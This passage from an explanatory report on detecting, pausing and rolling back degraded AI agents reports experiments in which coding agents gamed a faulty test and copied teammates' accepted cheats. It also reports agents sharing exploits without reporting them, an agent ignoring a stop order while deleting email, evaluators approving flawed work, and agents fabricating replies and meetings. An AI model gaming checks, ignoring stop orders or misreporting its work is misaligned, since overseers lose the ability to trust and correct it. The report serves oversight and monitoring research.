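Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer. The rules forbade tricks such as detecting the faulty test and returning that answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

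In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' submissions. The harness labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a team where most agents cheat, a monitor that flags outliers would flag the few honest agents.

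Vaid gives two explanations for the spread. The label may act as permission, and the teammate's code supplies a method. Both seem to matter. A sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat without an example to copy. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. The method could explain much of the copying that remained.

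In one experiment, a reviewer placed between the agents ran on the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a copy of the same model can be a strict reviewer when there is a written rule and the violation is visible in the code. Cash had no such rule for deciding which customers deserved leniency. But the method still spread through the shared record, where 59 of the 172 workers read the cheats and then cheated themselves, even though almost all of the cheats were labeled "rejected". Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop this.

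Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. One cheater's submission in a record of six, all unlabelled, led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one message from an honest agent about the faulty test, and to 2 with two messages. Once the harness had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't always persist, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

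The cheating carried over mainly when the agent could still read the earlier conversation. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting the agent with only those notes would therefore have removed most of the increase in cheating.

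Cheating has also spread outside such controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another incident, in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The foundation has no evidence that any of them tried to report it. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board's own influence is hard to estimate.

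### Reviewers from another model family

If copies of a model share blind spots, a reviewer from another developer should share fewer, which would lower s in the formula above. Some evidence supports this. In the self-review experiments described earlier, reviewers from another family made fewer rejections per useful repair. In Vaid's experiments, agents based on several OpenAI models and two open models cheated far more often after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A reviewer that reacts so differently to the same record might notice problems the workers have come to accept, although Vaid tested Claude only as a worker.

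The programming experiments seem to point the same way. The rule-triggered reviewer raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 12 points for DeepSeek and 15 for Gemini, which both got advice from a GPT model, but by only 5 for MiniMax-M2.5, which got advice from a newer MiniMax model. However, MiniMax-M2.5 was the strongest of the three agents, so it had fewer failures left to fix, and the two advisers may not have been equally capable. Liu and colleagues also chose advisers stronger than the agents they advised, which alone could explain much of the improvement. A scheduled reviewer from another family also turned successful runs into failures, 16 of DeepSeek's and 11 of Gemini's, so using an adviser from a different developer does not prevent bad advice.

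A fair comparison would give the same runs to equally capable reviewers from the agent's own model family and from others, and count both the faults they found and the healthy runs they interrupted. It would also cover several kinds of work, because a family that resists a fault in one kind may be prone to it in another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, roughly the reverse of Vaid's own result.

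## Choosing checks, setting alarms and restoring the agent

No single check covers everything that can go wrong with the tea agent, so its owner has to combine several. The table compares the main candidates. In the last column, "deployment" means that somebody has used the check on a working system, which doesn't show how many faults the check misses.

| Check | Compares the agent with | Can reveal | Tends to miss | Delay | Cost | Access needed | Support |
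|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of finished work | Expected amount of work | Idle or stalled agents | Agents busy with the wrong thing | Hours to days | Very low | Other systems' logs | Deployment |
| Reconciliation | Records the agent can't edit | False beliefs about facts | Shifted goals, changes of character | Until the next comparison | Low | Bank, stock and supplier records | Experiment, mostly on coding agents |
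| Fixed conditions | Limits written in code | Impossible promises | Faults nobody foresaw | None if the harness blocks the action | Very low | Tools and databases | Deployment |
| List of rules | The owner's wording | Missing or altered rules | Rules the agent reads but ignores | None after a compaction | Very low | Context | Experiment |
| Test question to a copy | A known healthy answer | The fault the question targets | Other faults | Until the next question | A few model calls | Copy of the context | Experiment on models, proposal for working agents |
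| Fresh copy | The same model without the history | Harm from the agent's own history | Weaknesses of the model itself | Dozens of decisions | High | Context and verified facts | Proposal |
| Action counts | Healthy earlier runs | Idleness, loops, new habits | Wrong content, faults present from the start | Steps to weeks | Very low | Tool log | Experiment |
| Reviewer model | Written standards | Visible mistakes, skipped steps | Blind spots it shares with the agent | Until the next review | Moderate to high | Transcript or live system | Experiment and deployment |
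| Activations | The model's default character | Persona drift | False beliefs, lost rules | Almost none | Low after calibration | Model internals | Experiment |
| Profit and other outcomes | The owner's real aim | Faults that cost money | The cause of the loss | Weeks | Very low | Accounts | Deployment |

Shifted goals are the least well covered by checks. The two checks best suited to them are asking the agent questions that force a decision and comparing it with a fresh copy, but both have so far only been proposed for working agents.

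A reviewer can be expensive. On one project, Anthropic's harness with a planner and a separate evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a working game. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. With a newer model, the evaluator was worth its cost only on the parts of a project the model couldn't do reliably alone.

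### How many alarms are true

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, with 94.7% detection and 11.8% false alarms, 36 of the 40 alarms were true, because more than half of the runs contained a violation. Faults are probably much rarer in a working shop. If 2% of runs are degraded, the share of true alarms is

(0.02 × 0.947) / (0.02 × 0.947 + 0.98 × 0.118) ≈ 14%

In 10,000 runs, the owner would get 189 true alarms and 1,156 false ones. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 5% to 27%, so the share of true alarms could range from about 28% down to 7%. The false alarm rate would have to be below 2% for half of the alarms to be true.

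Checking the flagged runs a second time with a different method can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the second check catches 80% of degraded runs, raises false alarms on 5% of healthy ones, and makes its errors independently of the first. About 152 true alarms and 58 false ones remain, so 72% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the two checks together catch only 76% of degraded runs. An owner could therefore run a lightweight monitor all the time and compare the agent with a fresh copy only after an alarm.

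The number of false alarms an owner can accept depends on the response each one triggers. Putting a rule back into the context does little harm, but blocking an action can ruin a healthy run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a small guard model reviewed every action GPT-5.4 proposed and blocked those it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate on engineering tasks fell from 62% to 34%. Some of the blocks may have been justified, but the harness also blocked an action whenever the guard crashed or gave an unreadable answer.

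False alarms also accumulate. With a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An hourly check in the tea shop's ten-hour day adds up to 100 checks in ten days. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in those 100 checks at 5%, each check would need a false alarm rate of about one in 2,000. Real checks aren't fully independent. If one harmless oddity in the notes sets off the alarm every hour, some runs will produce dozens of false alarms and most will produce none.

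### How long a fault lasts before an alarm

Suppose the harness runs a check every k steps and each check catches a fault with probability d. A fault can start anywhere between two checks, so the next one comes k/2 steps later on average. It takes 1/d checks on average to catch the fault, and each one after the first adds k steps. The expected delay is

k/2 + k(1/d − 1) = k(1/d − 1/2)

With a check every 50 steps and an 80% chance that each check detects the degradation, the average delay before detection is 37.5 steps. Checking twice as often would halve the delay but double the number of false alarms.

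The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that repeated checks are independent. A degraded agent that passes a check once will probably pass it again, since the reason it passed is usually still there. If the tea agent can recite its goal while neglecting it, it can do so at every hourly check. In the Claw-Eval test, the judge missed the same 12 violations even after it received the server's logs.

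Suppose three quarters of faults are easy and the check always catches them, but it catches the rest only 20% of the time. The average detection chance is still 80%, but the expected delay doubles to 75 steps. After three checks, 12.8% of faults remain undetected, compared with 0.8% if the misses were independent.

In this example, the first check misses 20% of faults. Running it again reduces the share missed to 16%. Adding a different check instead, one that catches only half of all faults but misses them independently of the first, reduces it to 10%. A mediocre second check can therefore catch more of the remaining faults than another run of a good one, provided that it uses a different kind of evidence.

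### Pausing the agent and keeping the evidence

Suppose a reconciliation at nine on Tuesday morning shows no order for Assam in the supplier's system. The tea agent has already sold 34 tins and has six in stock.

Some alarms don't call for a pause. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors that agents made in browser and desktop tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, so pausing them immediately could have interrupted a repair. One of the errors was typing a departure city into the browser's address bar, which is easy to notice on the next screen. The tea agent's error is harder for the agent itself to notice, and its next step may be another sale. Waiting makes more sense when the next few actions are reversible.

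Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from the last few steps, which errors would persist. It identified 59–75% of the persistent errors, depending on the agent's model, but they didn't test whether intervening on its predictions helps.

The harness has to enforce the pause, because an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's agent did while deleting her email. For the tea agent, the harness would block sales, orders and outgoing emails but still allow lookups.

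Before anyone edits anything, the harness should save the context, the notes, the full transcript and the state of the database. Another compaction could destroy the evidence of how the fault began. The AgentRewind harness records every model call and tool call, along with the version of the working folder before and after each one, so an investigator can find the step at which a file changed.

### Finding the first wrong belief

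The search starts from the discrepancy and works backwards. Tuesday's claim about sixty tins came from Monday night's notes, which came from the lunchtime summary, which came from a note written just after the supplier's reply. The agent's explanation can help narrow the search, but it also needs checking. Claudius, for example, explained its recovery by citing a meeting that never took place.

An investigator can find when a wrong belief entered without reading every checkpoint the harness saved. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the range that can't contain the change, and repeat. A thousand checkpoints take about ten tests. This method fails if the belief comes and goes.

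Work that came after the mistake isn't necessarily wrong. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) follow the links between an agent's notes, claims and actions, and ignore later steps that aren't linked to the mistake. In the tea shop, the café's order and the 8% price rise depend on the imaginary delivery, but most of the morning's replies to customers don't. Tracing these links is possible only if the harness recorded which notes the agent used at each step.

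### Correcting the agent where it is

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what is wrong and let it continue, but how the message is delivered affects the agent's response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested six models on failed tool calls. When the error came in the usual tool message, five of them retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When the harness put the error in a separate note, those five nearly always responded correctly. But when one form of the note replaced the failed exchange in the history, the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling the tool after errors that retrying could not fix.

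A warning may not be enough if the old text remains in the agent's context. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), agents read an altered file, formed an answer, and often repeated it after the file was restored. Alerts used few tokens but missed cases. Showing the agent exactly what had changed led to recovery in 31 of 40 tasks, but used three times as many tokens as an ideal reference method. A harness that replaced the outdated text in the context recovered as many cases as the reference.

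These errors were recent. Correction gets harder once an agent has built on a mistake for several turns. The bank agent, for example, ignored the true balance after it had fabricated three replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found the same tendency in 15 models, which often committed to an early assumption and didn't recover from it.

### Rollback and restart

The alternatives are to return the agent to a saved checkpoint or to start again. Measured comparisons of these options are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls rollback the rarest capability.

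Zhuang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their agents worked on engineering tasks, and after each submission a program reported the first requirement the agent hadn't met. The agent then carried on, restarted from the beginning with a record of its failures, or chose an earlier checkpoint and returned to it with a note.

| Test | Carry on | Restart | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
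| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 43% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 79% | 71% | 83% |
| 50 runs already stuck, GPT-5.4 | 8% | Not tested | 30% |

The last row is the most relevant to a degraded agent, because both methods started from identical copies of a failed state. Rollback's advantage may be smaller elsewhere than on MettleBench, because Zhuang and colleagues built that benchmark themselves and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench, rollback's lead over carrying on was four of 89 tasks, and restarting did worse than both.

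One task shows why the methods differ. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files without changing six deliberately broken ones. When it carried on after overwriting the six files, it couldn't recreate the originals. Restarting restored them but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 attempts failed. Rolling back to the moment before the cataloguing preserved both the original files and the repairs, and the agent finished the task.

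Rollback has to restore both the agent's context and its environment. Restoring only the context gave GPT-5.4 a success rate of 44%, compared with 62% when it carried on without a rollback. Its history no longer mentioned changes that were still on the disk, much as in Pakhomov's experiments with falsified histories. Restoring only the files gave 66%, and restoring both without the note about the failed attempt gave 51%.

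*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also found that rollback helps little without a record of what went wrong. On simulated science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 68% of the time with no recovery method, 69% with rollback alone, 70% with written lessons alone and 77% with both. An older method that rolled back about three times per task succeeded only 54% of the time, so unnecessary rollbacks can be worse than no recovery method.

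Their method restores the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, which keeps as much good work as possible. The agent may keep lessons about how its environment behaves, but not claims about the current state. After a rollback, the tea agent could keep "this supplier's first reply isn't a confirmation" but not "60 tins on the way".

In Zhuang's tests, an outside program had told the agent that its work was failing. An agent that is failing quietly gets no such signal, so one of the checks in the first table has to trigger the rollback.

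### Notes that bring the fault back

A restart clears the context but not the notes, so the tea agent's false belief survived Monday night.

Wang and colleagues measured how often such faults return. They planted false or outdated memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, told each repair method which memories were faulty, and checked whether the agent then gave the right answer. For the cases that passed, they loaded the repaired memory into a new session and repeated the last request. The final column below combines the two published rates.

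| Repair | Right answer | Of those, failed again | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memories | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| Delete the memories the agent had used | 34% | 43% | 19% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77% | 12% | 68% |
| Redo only the affected steps that the answer needs | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Redo nearly every step | 84% | 7% | 78% |

Redoing only the affected steps gave the most right answers at first, but redoing nearly everything produced the most lasting repairs, using four times as many model calls. Clearing the memory also destroyed all the good notes. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a single run per method. In a second set of 50 cases, only 6% of the faults fixed by the selective method came back, so that method's recurrence rate depends heavily on the kind of fault.

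An agent given a clean context needs a careful briefing. Raw history can pass on goal drift, and Salle and colleagues found that summaries can omit rules, so the harness should take the goal and the rules from the owner's copy. It should take facts about stock, payments and orders from outside records.

The agent's old commentary is less useful. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in real chats with one-sentence summaries. The model's next answers were often as good or better, whereas deleting the whole history made them much worse. The study tested chats rather than agent runs, but the result suggests keeping what the owner and customers wrote and cutting most of what the agent wrote about it.

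### Repairing the shop and testing the repair

None of these steps delivers the café's tea. Rollback in AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder, and can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Someone still has to place a real order, tell the café and the other customers about the delay, offer refunds and reconsider the price rise. The restarted agent also needs a list of what has already been done outside its context. Otherwise it might order the sixty tins twice or send the café a second apology.

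After that, the agent may look healthy only because nobody asks for Assam that afternoon. Fixing one fault is also little evidence that the others are fixed. In the tasks Duan and colleagues studied, agents that corrected all of their errors completed 60% of tasks. Those that corrected only some completed 18%, slightly less than the 21% for agents that corrected none.

A better test recreates the situation that exposed the fault. The harness can give copies of the restarted agent a simulated order for twenty tins and count how many accept it without the stock to fill it. If none of n independent copies fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or roughly 10% for 30 copies. The owner should repeat the test after the next compaction and the following morning, once the agent has reread its notes.
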